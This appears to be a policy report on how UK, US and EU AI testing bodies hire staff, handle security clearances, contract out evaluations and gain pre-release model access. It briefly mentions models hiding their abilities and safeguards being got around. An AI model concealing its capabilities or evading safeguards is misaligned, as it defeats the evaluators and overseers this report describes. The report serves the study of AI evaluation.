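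EU institutions also face pressure to balance nationalities. According to the European Court of Auditors, they must recruit on the broadest possible geographical basis but can't reserve a post for any country. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, described the pressure to Transformer as an "implicit political desire". Transformer reported that this pressure slowed the office's hiring, but it is hard to say by how much because an informal preference leaves no record.

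Both senior AI Office posts that were empty in autumn 2025 have now been filled. In December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the safety unit would get its first head, a specialist in digital policy. The post had been vacant for 18 months. Filling the post of lead scientific adviser took longer. According to an undated University of Oxford notice, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, the job went to a professor of verification and control as the EU began to enforce key parts of the AI Act. That suggests a date around August 2026, some 20 months after applications closed.

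The adviser's job was central to testing. The advertisement, quoted by Euronews (2025), asked for someone to lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, especially evaluations. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission at one point looked for a candidate among its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024) that the Commission was very unlikely to have a suitable scientist on its staff. The eventual choice of an Oxford professor fits their view, but by then the office had gone without a lead scientist through the first year of its code of practice.

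The results of the 2026 recruitment rounds are harder to judge. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July, slightly below the "over 40" Commissioner Virkkunen had given for the safety unit. The two may have counted different people. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That number is close to the 40 or so contract jobs the Commission advertised that summer for 2027. If these were the same jobs, the new staff had not yet arrived. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts with two-year terms, announced in June in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), but they advise the office and do not replace its staff.

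Candidates for the contract jobs have to apply months before a vacancy opens. They had to register in EPSO's database and express interest to the European Commission by 8 September 2026. When a vacancy comes up in 2027, the Commission will search for the best matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. An engineer who applied on time could wait 15 months for a one-year contract. The European Parliament's *Organisational mismanagement of the European personnel selection office (EPSO) competitions* (2025) called on EPSO to explain how it shortlists people for these tests and to announce the dates well in advance.

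### American shortcuts and the hiring freeze

Direct-hire authority lets US agencies appoint staff without the usual ranking of applicants when candidates are in severely short supply. NIST used it in 2026 to advertise for a member of technical staff on CAISI's frontier assessment team. All applicants who met the minimum qualifications went to the hiring official, and veterans got no preference. NIST still required a drug test and a financial disclosure. The team was not hiring as of 30 September, but NIST gives no reason, so this is not evidence of a budget problem or a hiring rule.

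Direct hire mainly shortens the stage before an offer and does little to reduce the 46 days after one. Managers also have to know about it to use it, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that 26% of hiring managers in fiscal 2024 did not know about the hiring flexibilities available to them.

Agencies can also bring in outsiders temporarily, but each route has a catch for a body that wants people from AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI describes three:

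- Exchanges under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let an agency share a person's cost with their home institution. For-profit companies can't take part, so CAISSI could borrow a university professor this way but not an engineer from Google.
- Expert and consultant appointments are open to company staff, who may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do. At CAISSI, that could rule out running ordinary evaluations.
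- Schedule A appointments, which bypass the normal competition, allow a wider range of work but offer no way to share the cost.

Even these routes routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That is no faster than the average federal hire, although AI specialists may be harder to appoint than the average recruit. CAISI can also work with people it doesn't employ. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. The Tech Force could also do some of a small centre's recruiting, but it is unclear whether CAISI has received anyone from it.

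None of this helps if an agency can't open a post. President Trump froze federal civilian hiring on 20 January 2025 and later extended the freeze to 15 October, with exceptions for national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. The Congressional Research Service reports that in February he also ordered a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left. A larger budget would not raise that limit. When the extension ended in October, a new order required every agency to set up a committee to approve each vacancy.

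The administration also dismissed thousands of federal employees on probation in early 2025, most of them recent recruits. Most staff at a centre founded in 2024 were recent recruits, so it was especially exposed to such dismissals. The 2026 job notice is unlikely to have reassured applicants, because NIST warned that a recruit might have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job would end unless the recruit received written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest".

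Earlier, the centre had recruited quickly. Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that it hired Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as head of AI safety within about three months of its founding. The AI Office took 18 months to fill the equivalent post.

### What speed costs

The case for open competition is in some ways stronger for AI testers than for other officials. Few people can do the work, and many of them have worked together or for the same handful of companies. A testing body that hires through personal contacts could easily end up with staff who share the same assumptions about which risks matter. But advertising a job publicly adds little if only 30 people could do it and the director already knows them all.

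Class approvals deal with this fairly well, because the Civil Service Commission sets the conditions in advance and publishes the names of the best-paid recruits. Oversight is looser for exceptions that departments grant themselves. After several such appointments attracted attention in 2024, the Commission reviewed them and was largely satisfied, but it made six recommendations, including on record-keeping and internal challenge. A year later, only about half of the organisations had fully implemented them.

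The American safeguards look weaker. Standard federal job notices now include four essay questions, one of which asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders. In CAISI's notice the answers were optional and NIST promised not to score them, but an applicant might still wonder how a blank answer would be read. Without a ranking, an official can also more easily choose on political grounds. A tester who needs a certificate to stay beyond the first year has more reason than a permanent employee to worry about reporting an unwelcome result.

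Faster hiring can also leave less time to deal with conflicts of interest. CAISSI's recruits file their financial disclosure within 30 days of starting work, so someone who used to work for an AI developer could be testing models for several weeks before an ethics official sees what shares they own. The ban on working on matters that affect one's own finances applies from the first day, but until the official sees the form, enforcement depends largely on the recruit's honesty. Asking recruits to submit the form when they accept the job would solve this without adding much delay.

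The quicker routes also tend to bring in temporary staff. CAISSI's direct-hire notice allowed extensions of up to four years, and EU contract agents can stay for six years at most. The European Court of Auditors accepts that temporary recruitment is generally faster, but warns that institutions lose knowledge when these people leave. AISI will face this problem around spring 2027, when the first of the 24-month appointments on the 2025 list should run out. At that level of pay, AISI needs the Commission's approval to extend them.

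## How much do security clearances delay the work?

Testers who need a security clearance can wait from a few weeks to more than half a year. In the UK, ministers report that the vetting service meets its targets, which in 2023 were 25 days for most ordinary clearances and 95 days for most of the highest ones. In the US, the highest clearances took 148 days on average in early 2026, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. There seems to be no public record of a clearance delay holding up the testing of an AI model. The rules on who can get a clearance, which exclude foreign experts in the US and many recent arrivals in the UK, probably matter more than the wait.

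### Which testers need a clearance

A security clearance is official approval, after background checks, to see classified information. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, a tester may have to compare its answers with methods that governments keep secret. The choice of test questions can also reveal what intelligence services know about a hostile group. A government may also want to classify dangerous results, such as a reliable way to get weapons instructions out of a model, at least until the developer has fixed the fault.

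Much of the work involves no secrets. Engineers need no clearance to build testing software, measure a model's general ability or study models that are already public. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, requirements vary and some roles need no vetting (the British term for these checks).

AISI also requires clearances for some staff who aren't weapons specialists. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a job notice from 2025, was for someone to study trends in AI and help brief officials. The successful candidate needed a Security Check, the middle of the three common British levels, and had to be willing to undergo Developed Vetting, the highest.

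### The British and American levels

UK Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, does the clearance checks for all departments. The government's guidance, *National security vetting* (2024), sets out what each clearance level allows. Every civil servant first passes a baseline check, which is not a clearance.

| Level | What it allows | What the checks add | UK residence AISI usually expects |
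|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline check | Ordinary official information | Identity, right to work, employment history, criminal record | None stated |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Work near people, places or information that terrorists might target | Security questionnaire, old convictions, MI5 records | 2 years |
| Security Check | Regular access to SECRET material, some supervised access to TOP SECRET | Credit and financial history | 2 years |
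| Developed Vetting | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | Full review of finances, long interview, interviews with referees | 10 years |

The Developed Vetting interview usually lasts about three hours. It covers family, money, foreign travel, past drug use and general political views, according to UK Security Vetting's guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*.

AISI usually requires at least two years of UK residence for a Security Check, as it did in its 2025 notice, which is more lenient than some departments. The Home Office's *Security Checks* page lists three years for a Counter-Terrorist Check and five for a Security Check, though a shorter stay does not automatically rule someone out. Abena Oppong-Asare, answering for the Cabinet Office in July 2025, also gave three years as the recommended period for a Counter-Terrorist Check, explaining that the checks mean little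 if someone hasn't lived in the country long enough to leave records.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality, but the residency requirement for security clearance makes this less useful. An engineer from San Francisco would usually have to live in Britain for two years before getting a Security Check, so someone who moved there for one of AISI's 24-month appointments would qualify at about the time the job ended.

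In the US, the main clearance levels are Secret and Top Secret. The government is moving to a three-tier system of investigations, in which a moderate tier covers Secret clearances and a high tier covers Top Secret ones. An agency collects the applicant's forms, an investigator checks the applicant's background, and then officials decide whether to grant access. Some posts also require a polygraph.

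The main American restriction is citizenship. The Institute for Law & AI points out that responding to an AI crisis would often require clearances that only US citizens can get, which would exclude a significant share of the AI experts living in the country. It adds that rules on past drug use may disqualify or deter others, especially in Silicon Valley.

### What auditors found

UK Security Vetting (UKSV) fell far short of its own targets in 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), which covers results up to November 2022. UKSV aimed to complete 85% of Counter-Terrorist and Security Checks within 25 days and 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days. It completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases on time in April 2022, and on-time completion of the other checks fell to a low of 15% that September. In 2022/23,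 30% of Developed Vetting cases took more than 180 days, compared with under 4% three years earlier.

Requests had risen by more than half in 2021/22 as hiring recovered from the pandemic. UKSV had 877 staff in November 2022 but estimated that it needed 1,145, and its old computer system kept breaking down. The auditors also found that more applicants were dropping out of Developed Vetting because they had found other jobs. They did not assess how the delays affected departments' work.

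UKSV expected to underspend its reform budget by £6.5 million in 2022/23, partly because the Cabinet Office had not approved the full plan. It also struggled to recruit digital specialists, which it blamed on the terms it could offer. Departments paid for vetting in proportion to their use, but they had to get it from UKSV, so a department with spare money could not buy faster checks elsewhere.

In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, compared 305 official statistics from seven agencies for April to June 2024 with the agencies' own case records. GAO found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on processing times, 36 were inaccurate.

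Most of those 36 errors had the same cause. Official averages were meant to exclude only the slowest 10% of cases, measured from start to finish. But the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, also excluded the slowest 10% at each stage. This made clearances from 2020 to 2024 look faster than they were. At one agency, the first stage appeared to take 28 days when the correct average was 36. The figures also left out up to 15 days that applicants spent completing and correcting their forms.

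GAO's sample of seven agencies was not representative, but the faulty method affected nearly all federal clearances. DCSA corrected the method for figures from October 2024 onwards. In a separate review of the government's vetting software, GAO found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance rose between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

### Processing times in 2025 and 2026

American clearance times have since improved a good deal. The figures below come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee vetting reform. They measure the time from the first request for information to the final decision in the fastest 90% of cases.

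| Period | Moderate tier, including Secret | High tier, including Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 109 days | 220 days |
| October to December 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
| January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| April to June 2026 (projected) | 82 days | 146 days |
| Target | 40 days | 75 days |

Even after this improvement, both tiers take about twice as long as their targets. The council also warned that DCSA's number of open cases had started to grow again in spring 2026, which could slow investigations later in the year.

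Defence contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported later in 2026 that a first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average and a Secret clearance took 197. These averages include the slowest cases, so they are not directly comparable with the table. They may be a better guide for AI developers, whose engineers might need a clearance before a government could show them a classified flaw in their own model.

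The British government says its vetting backlog has gone. In 2023 United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) hired more staff and dealt with new Developed Vetting cases first, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2024). Its chief executive wrote in Civil Service World's *Vetting better* that UKSV had cleared its backlogs within about a year. Security minister Dan Jarvis told MPs in November 2025 that UKSV was meeting all its targets (Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025), and he repeated this in April 2026.

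That claim is hard to check. In Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025), an MP asked for the average time at each level, and Jarvis gave no figures. In April, he said that detailed figures could prejudice national security (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). But Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, publishes its times on its website. Clearances at a level called Negative Vetting 1 averaged 70 days over the year to November 2026, up from 53 in 2025/26. If Australia can publish such averages safely, Britain probably could too.

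### From job advert to cleared tester

Suppose AISI advertises a job on 4 January 2027, and CAISI asks to fill one the same day. The British dates below assume three weeks for applications, five for tests and interviews, two for baseline checks and the security questionnaire, and two months' notice at the candidate's old job. They use the 2023 vetting targets because the government has published no newer figures. The American dates use average federal hiring times of 55 days to an accepted offer and 46 more to the first day. They assume vetting starts when the candidate accepts and takes 148 days.

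| | AISI, Security Check | AISI, Developed Vetting | CAISSI, Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring starts | 4 January | 4 January | 4 January |
| Candidate accepts | 1 March | 1 March | 28 February |
| Vetting starts | 15 March | 15 March | 28 February |
| Clearance arrives | 9 April | 18 June | 26 July |
| First day at work | 9 June | 18 August | 15 April |
| Classified work starts | 9 June | 18 August | 26 July |
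| Total | 22 weeks | 32 weeks | 29 weeks |

The British recruits start after their clearance arrives because UKSV advises applicants not to leave their current job until then. Even a fast check therefore delays their start. Without vetting, the recruit in the first column could have given notice on 1 March and started at the beginning of May. Waiting for the Security Check before giving notice adds 39 days.

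Some of these steps could overlap. If the recruit gave notice on accepting the offer, the Security Check would finish during the notice period and cause no delay. The recruit would risk being left without a job if the check went badly, but AISI could reduce that risk by guaranteeing some unclassified work in the meantime. Someone who needed Developed Vetting could then start unclassified work in May and classified work on 18 June, two months earlier than in the table.

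Vetting can't start much earlier, because an employer must first sponsor the applicant, confirm that the role needs a clearance and complete the baseline checks. If AISI started Developed Vetting only when someone arrived, a 95-day case would take up 13% of a 24-month appointment, and a six-month case would take up a quarter.

A testing body could not clear new staff in time to test a particular model. Developers tend to give outside testers days or weeks with a model before its release. If AISI had four weeks, a Security Check that took 25 days would leave three days for the test. Testing bodies therefore need enough cleared staff before a model arrives. Slow vetting mainly limits how quickly they can expand their staff or replace people who leave.

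### Has vetting delayed an AI testing body?

The case that security clearances have delayed the work of government AI safety bodies rests on general backlogs. *Government security vetting*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, says that vetting is often the biggest cause of delay when civil servants take up new roles, and that Developed Vetting can take more than six months. The Institute for Law & AI lists clearances among four main barriers to bringing outside AI experts into the US government during a crisis. It says clearance usually takes several months for Secret, and six months to over a year for Top Secret with access to the most sensitive intelligence.

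Neither gives an example of a testing body that postponed a test or lost a recruit because of vetting. The British audit can't provide one either, since AISI did not exist in 2022. Governments say little about vetting, so such cases could easily have gone unreported. Still, AISI grew to about 200 people under these rules, so vetting can't have severely limited its overall size. It may have limited the smaller group that handles classified work, but AISI doesn't publish how many of its staff hold each clearance. At CAISI, any effect of vetting would be hard to separate from the effect of its small budget.

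### Ways around the wait

The simplest remedy is to keep as much work as possible unclassified. An uncleared team can build the tests, run the model and study its general behaviour, while a few cleared colleagues handle the dangerous details. This also makes better use of foreign recruits. But someone who built a test may not be allowed to see why the model failed it.

Partner agencies, such as the departments on CAISSI's testing taskforce, can supply staff with clearances. A cleared scientist at one of them could write the sensitive questions and grade the answers, and CAISSI's engineers would see only the scores. This arrangement would suit a centre as small as CAISSI, but CAISSI would have to compete with the partner's other work for the scientist's time.

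Agencies can also let people start before the checks are complete. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80% of US workers who undergo vetting can begin on a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. From April to June 2026, these decisions took an average of 24 days in the high tier and 11 days in the moderate tier. People who start this way still need an interim clearance to read classified material before the final decision. The Institute for Law & AI wants agencies to grant more interim clearances. The risk is that an investigator later finds a serious problem with someone who has already seen classified material.

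Britain allows something similar on a small scale. In exceptional cases, staff who have passed only the baseline check can see SECRET material under supervision if their security team agrees in writing. It is unclear how often departments make exceptions of any kind. In UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026), an MP asked how many people without the necessary clearance the Foreign Office had exempted in 2025. The minister declined to comment on security matters.

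A British department with only a few urgent cases may not need an exemption. In 2022 departments could ask UKSV to prioritise up to 3% of their requests, and the National Audit Office found that UKSV consistently met its target for these even while ordinary cases were far behind. If that allowance still exists, AISI's parent department could use part of it for testers.

Accepting a clearance someone already holds is much faster than processing a new one. Within the US defence department, now called the Department of War, it takes one or two days to accept a clearance when someone moves to a new organisation. In 2019 it took about 40 days, according to earlier figures from the Performance Accountability Council. The published times do not cover moves to other departments, such as Commerce, which CAISI is part of. GAO reported in January 2024 that the government had no reliable data on how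 often agencies accept each other's clearances.

This helps CAISSI borrow a scientist from a defence laboratory, but not hire an engineer who has spent ten years at an AI company and never held a clearance. For such people, the Institute for Law & AI wants the government to vet the members of its proposed reserve in advance. Going by the institute's estimate of clearance times, the government might have to start vetting some of them more than a year before it needed them.

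## What can these bodies buy or contract out, and how fast?

A testing body that can't hire or security-clear enough experts can pay outsiders to do some of the work. It can buy a set of questions about chemical weapons, a laboratory study of whether a model helps beginners, software for running tests, or cloud services. It can also fund university research. But public purchasing can be slow even when there is enough money. The EU AI Office took about six and a half months to go from calling for bids to publicly naming a winner, and officials at one US department say a new contract can take two years.

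Contractors let a small expert staff do more, but someone in government still has to decide what to buy and whether the result is any good.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose CAISSI wants to buy 500 new questions to test whether models help people make biological weapons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) divides a federal purchase into the work before a contract is awarded, the award, and the work afterwards.

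Before the award, CAISSI has to define what it needs, research the market and write a call for bids. Market research protects taxpayers from paying for custom work that someone already sells, and an open call makes it harder to favour one supplier, but both take time. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that ordinary contracts can take two years to award, partly because of market research and an approval process of up to a year. They said this is too slow for agencies to buy anything innovative.

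Defining what it needs may be the hardest part for a testing body. It can easily write a contract for 500 test questions, but a supplier could deliver 500 poor ones and still expect payment. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet. Officials on Maven, a military programme that searches images for potential targets, started without clear requirements and found they couldn't hold suppliers to account.

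Officials then compare the bids, negotiate a price and choose a supplier. Setting criteria in advance guards against favouritism, but writing them requires expertise. Veterans Affairs staff buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to write the criteria because they had too few technical experts.

After awarding the contract, CAISSI would have to check the work and enforce the terms, including those on who owns the questions. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, couldn't share the results of an AI damage-assessment tool with other federal and state bodies because it hadn't obtained the rights to do so. CAISSI would want its contract to let it share the questions with AISI and to bar the supplier from selling them to developers, whose models could then learn the answers.

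GAO's findings fit this example only roughly. The 13 purchases it studied at four agencies were not a representative sample, and most were of AI for the agencies' own use, such as chatbots and face matching at airports. The closest match is the Army's Project Linchpin, which included a contract for test and evaluation services. Two years is probably near the worst case for buying a set of tests, because an agency has to approve the security of an AI system before using it, and a list of questions raises fewer security problems.

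### Faster routes in the US

Agencies can avoid some of these steps, though each shortcut costs them something else.

| Route | How it works | Open to NIST? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contract | Suppliers compete to meet the agency's own specification | Yes | Slow |
| Order under an existing contract | The agency buys from approved suppliers on terms already negotiated | Yes | Little room for special terms |
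| "Other transaction" agreement | The agency negotiates outside most procurement rules | Unclear | Less transparency and accountability |
| Cooperative research agreement | A government laboratory and a partner do research together | Yes | The government can't pay the partner |
| Grant | The agency funds someone else's research | Yes | Little control over the result |

FEMA used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps draft disaster plans, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. Using the existing contract meant it couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the award. An existing contract would work well for a testing body buying cloud services, but badly for one buying a new kind of test.

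The defence department relies heavily on "other transaction" agreements. In July 2025 it signed four with leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Mahmood notes that Congress has let only a handful of civilian agencies use these agreements, and proposes extending the power across the government. This could matter to CAISSI because many specialists in AI testing are small non-profits with no federal contracts department, and the agreements can spare suppliers the special accounting systems that ordinary contracts may require. Mahmood also cites a 2025 GAO finding that delays get worse when a supplier doesn't know the federal rules.

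CAISSI has bought specialist tests even on its small budget. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity non-profit, reports that it won a CAISSI award for biological evaluations before winning similar work in Europe. CAISSI can't afford many such purchases, so slow procurement is probably not its main problem, though that could change with a bigger budget. If Congress added $90 million and CAISSI divided it in the proportions the Institute for Progress suggests, about $7.6 million would go to contracts and grants.

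### British contracts and grants

The Procurement Act 2023 has governed most new British public contracts since February 2025. In an ordinary competition, a department publishes a notice, invites bids and judges them against published criteria. Bidders get at least 25 days if they can bid electronically and have all the documents from the start. After announcing the winner, the department normally waits eight working days before signing, so that losing bidders can object. Together these periods take little more than five weeks, so most of the time in a longer purchase goes on deciding what to buy, judging the bids and getting approval.

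A department can sometimes skip the competition, for example when only one supplier can do the work or when it needs a prototype. It can also use a framework, in which suppliers compete once for a place on a list that departments then buy from. As in the US, a framework is more useful for standard software than for an unusual experiment.

AISI also funds more than 60 outside teams through £27 million in grants, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Because a grant is not a purchase, AISI doesn't have to run a procurement competition. Grant recipients usually have more freedom over their methods than contractors would. That freedom is helpful when nobody yet knows how to measure something, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities, but less so when AISI needs a finished test before a particular model comes out.

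### The EU's €9 million tender

The AI Act lets the EU AI Office monitor developers, evaluate their models and require them to reduce risks or restrict a model. The office sought contractors to help with this work through a European Commission call for bids titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The call was worth €9,080,000, divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

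Five of the six lots cover particular risks, and the sixth covers software for running evaluations. According to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by a procurement consultant, the Commission allotted €1.8 million to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million to cyber attacks and €1.8 million to loss of control over AI systems. That leaves about €3.5 million for harmful manipulation, wider risks to society and the evaluation software.

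Contractors on the risk lots hold workshops with the office to work out how a model could cause harm and how much risk would be too much. They then build tests. Some of these are private to the Commission, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them.

BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported the call on 17 July 2025 and gave a deadline of 25 August. SecureBio announced on 3 February 2026 that its consortium had won the first lot. Bidders therefore had 39 days, and the result became public 162 days after the deadline, for a total of 201 days. The Commission may have chosen the winner some weeks before SecureBio's announcement, but the total leaves out the time spent designing the tender, which the Future of Life Institute's newsletter had described as coming soon.

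More staff to judge the bids might have shortened those 162 days, but a larger tender would not have. The delay probably did limited harm, because developers didn't have to comply with the office's requests for information and access until August 2026. The same delay would do more harm if the office found a new danger in a model already in use and had no suitable test for it.

The non-profit FAR.AI leads the winning consortium, which also includes SecureBio and the research groups SaferAI and GovAI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models among the consortium's tasks. SecureBio, a small organisation, has now won biological testing work from both the EU and the US, and it also evaluates models for Anthropic. If only a few groups can do this work, bigger budgets in several countries may partly raise the prices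 those groups charge. The Commission also has to consider whether a contractor that helps it enforce the law should be working for a company subject to it.

### Letting a company build the test

The US centre used a cooperative research agreement to get a chemistry benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. It announced a partnership with the company Scale AI in February 2025, and Scale published the benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 expert-written questions on chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge.

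Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although its researchers had expected one.

This is a useful result, and Scale presumably bore most of the cost. The 20 months between announcement and publication include the research itself, so they don't measure procurement delay. But a partner that covers its own costs has its own reasons for taking part. Scale sells testing services to governments and companies, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that it could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. Meta, which makes some of the models a government might test, bought 49% of Scale in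 2025.

CAISSI kept some control. Fenkell said the government had chosen chemistry as the subject and should itself analyse the results and make policy decisions. The draft Great American AI Act would formalise a similar division. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, temporary outside staff doing AI work for an agency would have to certify that they will not perform "inherently governmental functions".

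### Who checks the contractor?

A few experts can check a good deal of routine work. Suppose a contractor marks a model's answers to 600 questions and gets one mark in ten wrong. A government chemist re-marks 60 answers chosen at random. The chance that all 60 marks are correct, and the problem goes unnoticed, is about:

0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

At 20 minutes an answer, the check would take 20 hours, but it would not show whether the contractor had asked the right questions. To judge that, the chemist has to know how someone might make a weapon and where a model could help, which is much of the knowledge the body was trying to buy.

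GAO found that all five agencies it interviewed, including the Commerce Department, had too little access to data scientists, software engineers and similar experts when buying AI. The shortage delayed purchases at the federal cybersecurity agency. A body that contracts out work because it can't hire experts may therefore also lack the experts it needs to choose and supervise the contractor.

AISI, with over 100 technical staff, is probably best placed to supervise contractors. The EU AI Office had just over 40 people in its safety unit in 2026, or about seven for each lot of the tender if they did nothing else. Pisonero Hernández reported that most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. They may therefore find it easier to judge the work of the cyber contractor than that of the one studying biological weapons. CAISSI's 20 to 30 employees could supervise a few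 contracts well but would struggle to supervise dozens.

Maven's managers reduced the risk by giving several suppliers small contracts and trying out their work before committing to larger ones. A testing body could do the same, or pay two suppliers to run the same test separately and then compare their results. Extra money does help here, though it can't entirely replace in-house experts. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, which advises the president on technology policy, reached a similar view in *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*. It wanted more federal support for independent auditors, with the government able to run evaluations itself as a backstop.

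### Private auditors and their clients

Governments can also leave the hiring of testers to developers. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISSI would license private "independent verification organizations", and developers with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one. The verifier would check whether the company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough, and would report to CAISSI. CAISSI could revoke a verifier's licence if it lacked independence or used obsolete methods. CAISSI would need up-to-date experts to recognise obsolete methods, so licensing would let it employ fewer people, but they would have to be just as skilled.

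The White House has a looser, voluntary arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed its accord on AI in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also plan to have minimum standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

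The accord also does not define who is qualified to do an audit or what makes an auditor independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. This gap is real, though Desai has an interest in stricter rules on who may do audits because she runs a firm that sells AI audits.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
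|---|---|---|---|
| EU tender | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission |
| Verifiers in the draft US law | Developer, from those CAISSI licenses | Developer | CAISSI |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer, with a board committee overseeing its response |

An auditor that depends on a developer for fees has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it has agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models, and Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Another of its evaluators, the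 non-profit METR, will at least publish the results of its risk assessments, so a lenient assessment will be easier to spot.

Embedding evaluators inside a company, as Anthropic plans, also risks making them less critical of it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff find it harder to criticise them. He also thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. Few public bodies could hire such a team under their pay ceilings.

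Private auditing may make public hiring harder. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is at least $200 million a year from each company, or 20 times CAISSI's budget, and some of it will pay for the kind of engineers CAISSI wants to hire.

A fairer way to pay for audits would be to collect fees from developers and let a public body choose the auditors. The draft American law would let CAISSI charge fees to verifiers and large developers, but each developer would still pick its own verifier. If CAISSI assigned the verifiers instead, a company couldn't choose a lenient one, but CAISSI would need enough experts to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

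## Do governments get to test models before release, and on what terms?

AISI and CAISI test many leading models before release, sometimes in versions without the usual safeguards. They need the developers' agreement, and the US government has shown that it can also interrupt British access. The EU AI Office has had a legal right to demand information and access since August 2026, but that right probably applies only once a model is on the European market.

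A bigger budget would let each body do more with the access it has, but would not get it models earlier or in less restricted versions.

### What "access" can mean

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its public release. The term doesn't specify when testing starts, how long it lasts, how much of the model the testers can access or what the developer tells them about it. Restricting any of these can make a dangerous model look safe.

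Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 September. The model can take over a company's computer network, but it succeeds in only one attempt in 20, and its safeguards normally make it refuse to try. A government team wants to know whether the model has this ability.

Timing matters because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. If government testers examine a model in June and the developer trains it further on computer security in July, their finding that it couldn't complete a hacking task may be true of the June version but not of the released one. If they start just before release, they have the right version but hardly any time to test it, and the developer has little chance to fix any problems. Ideally, the testers would prepare their tests on an early version and repeat them on the final one.

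The length of access limits how many times the testers can try. Say the team can set up, run and check ten attempts a week. Its chance of seeing at least one success is:

after one week: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

after six weeks: 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A team with only one week would more likely than not see the model fail every attempt. More computers would let the team run attempts in parallel, but someone would still have to check the results.

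The team would see only refusals through the public interface. It might report that the model is harmless, even though a hacker who later got around the safeguards would have the full ability. Testing a version without safeguards would show what the model can do. The team also needs the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards work.

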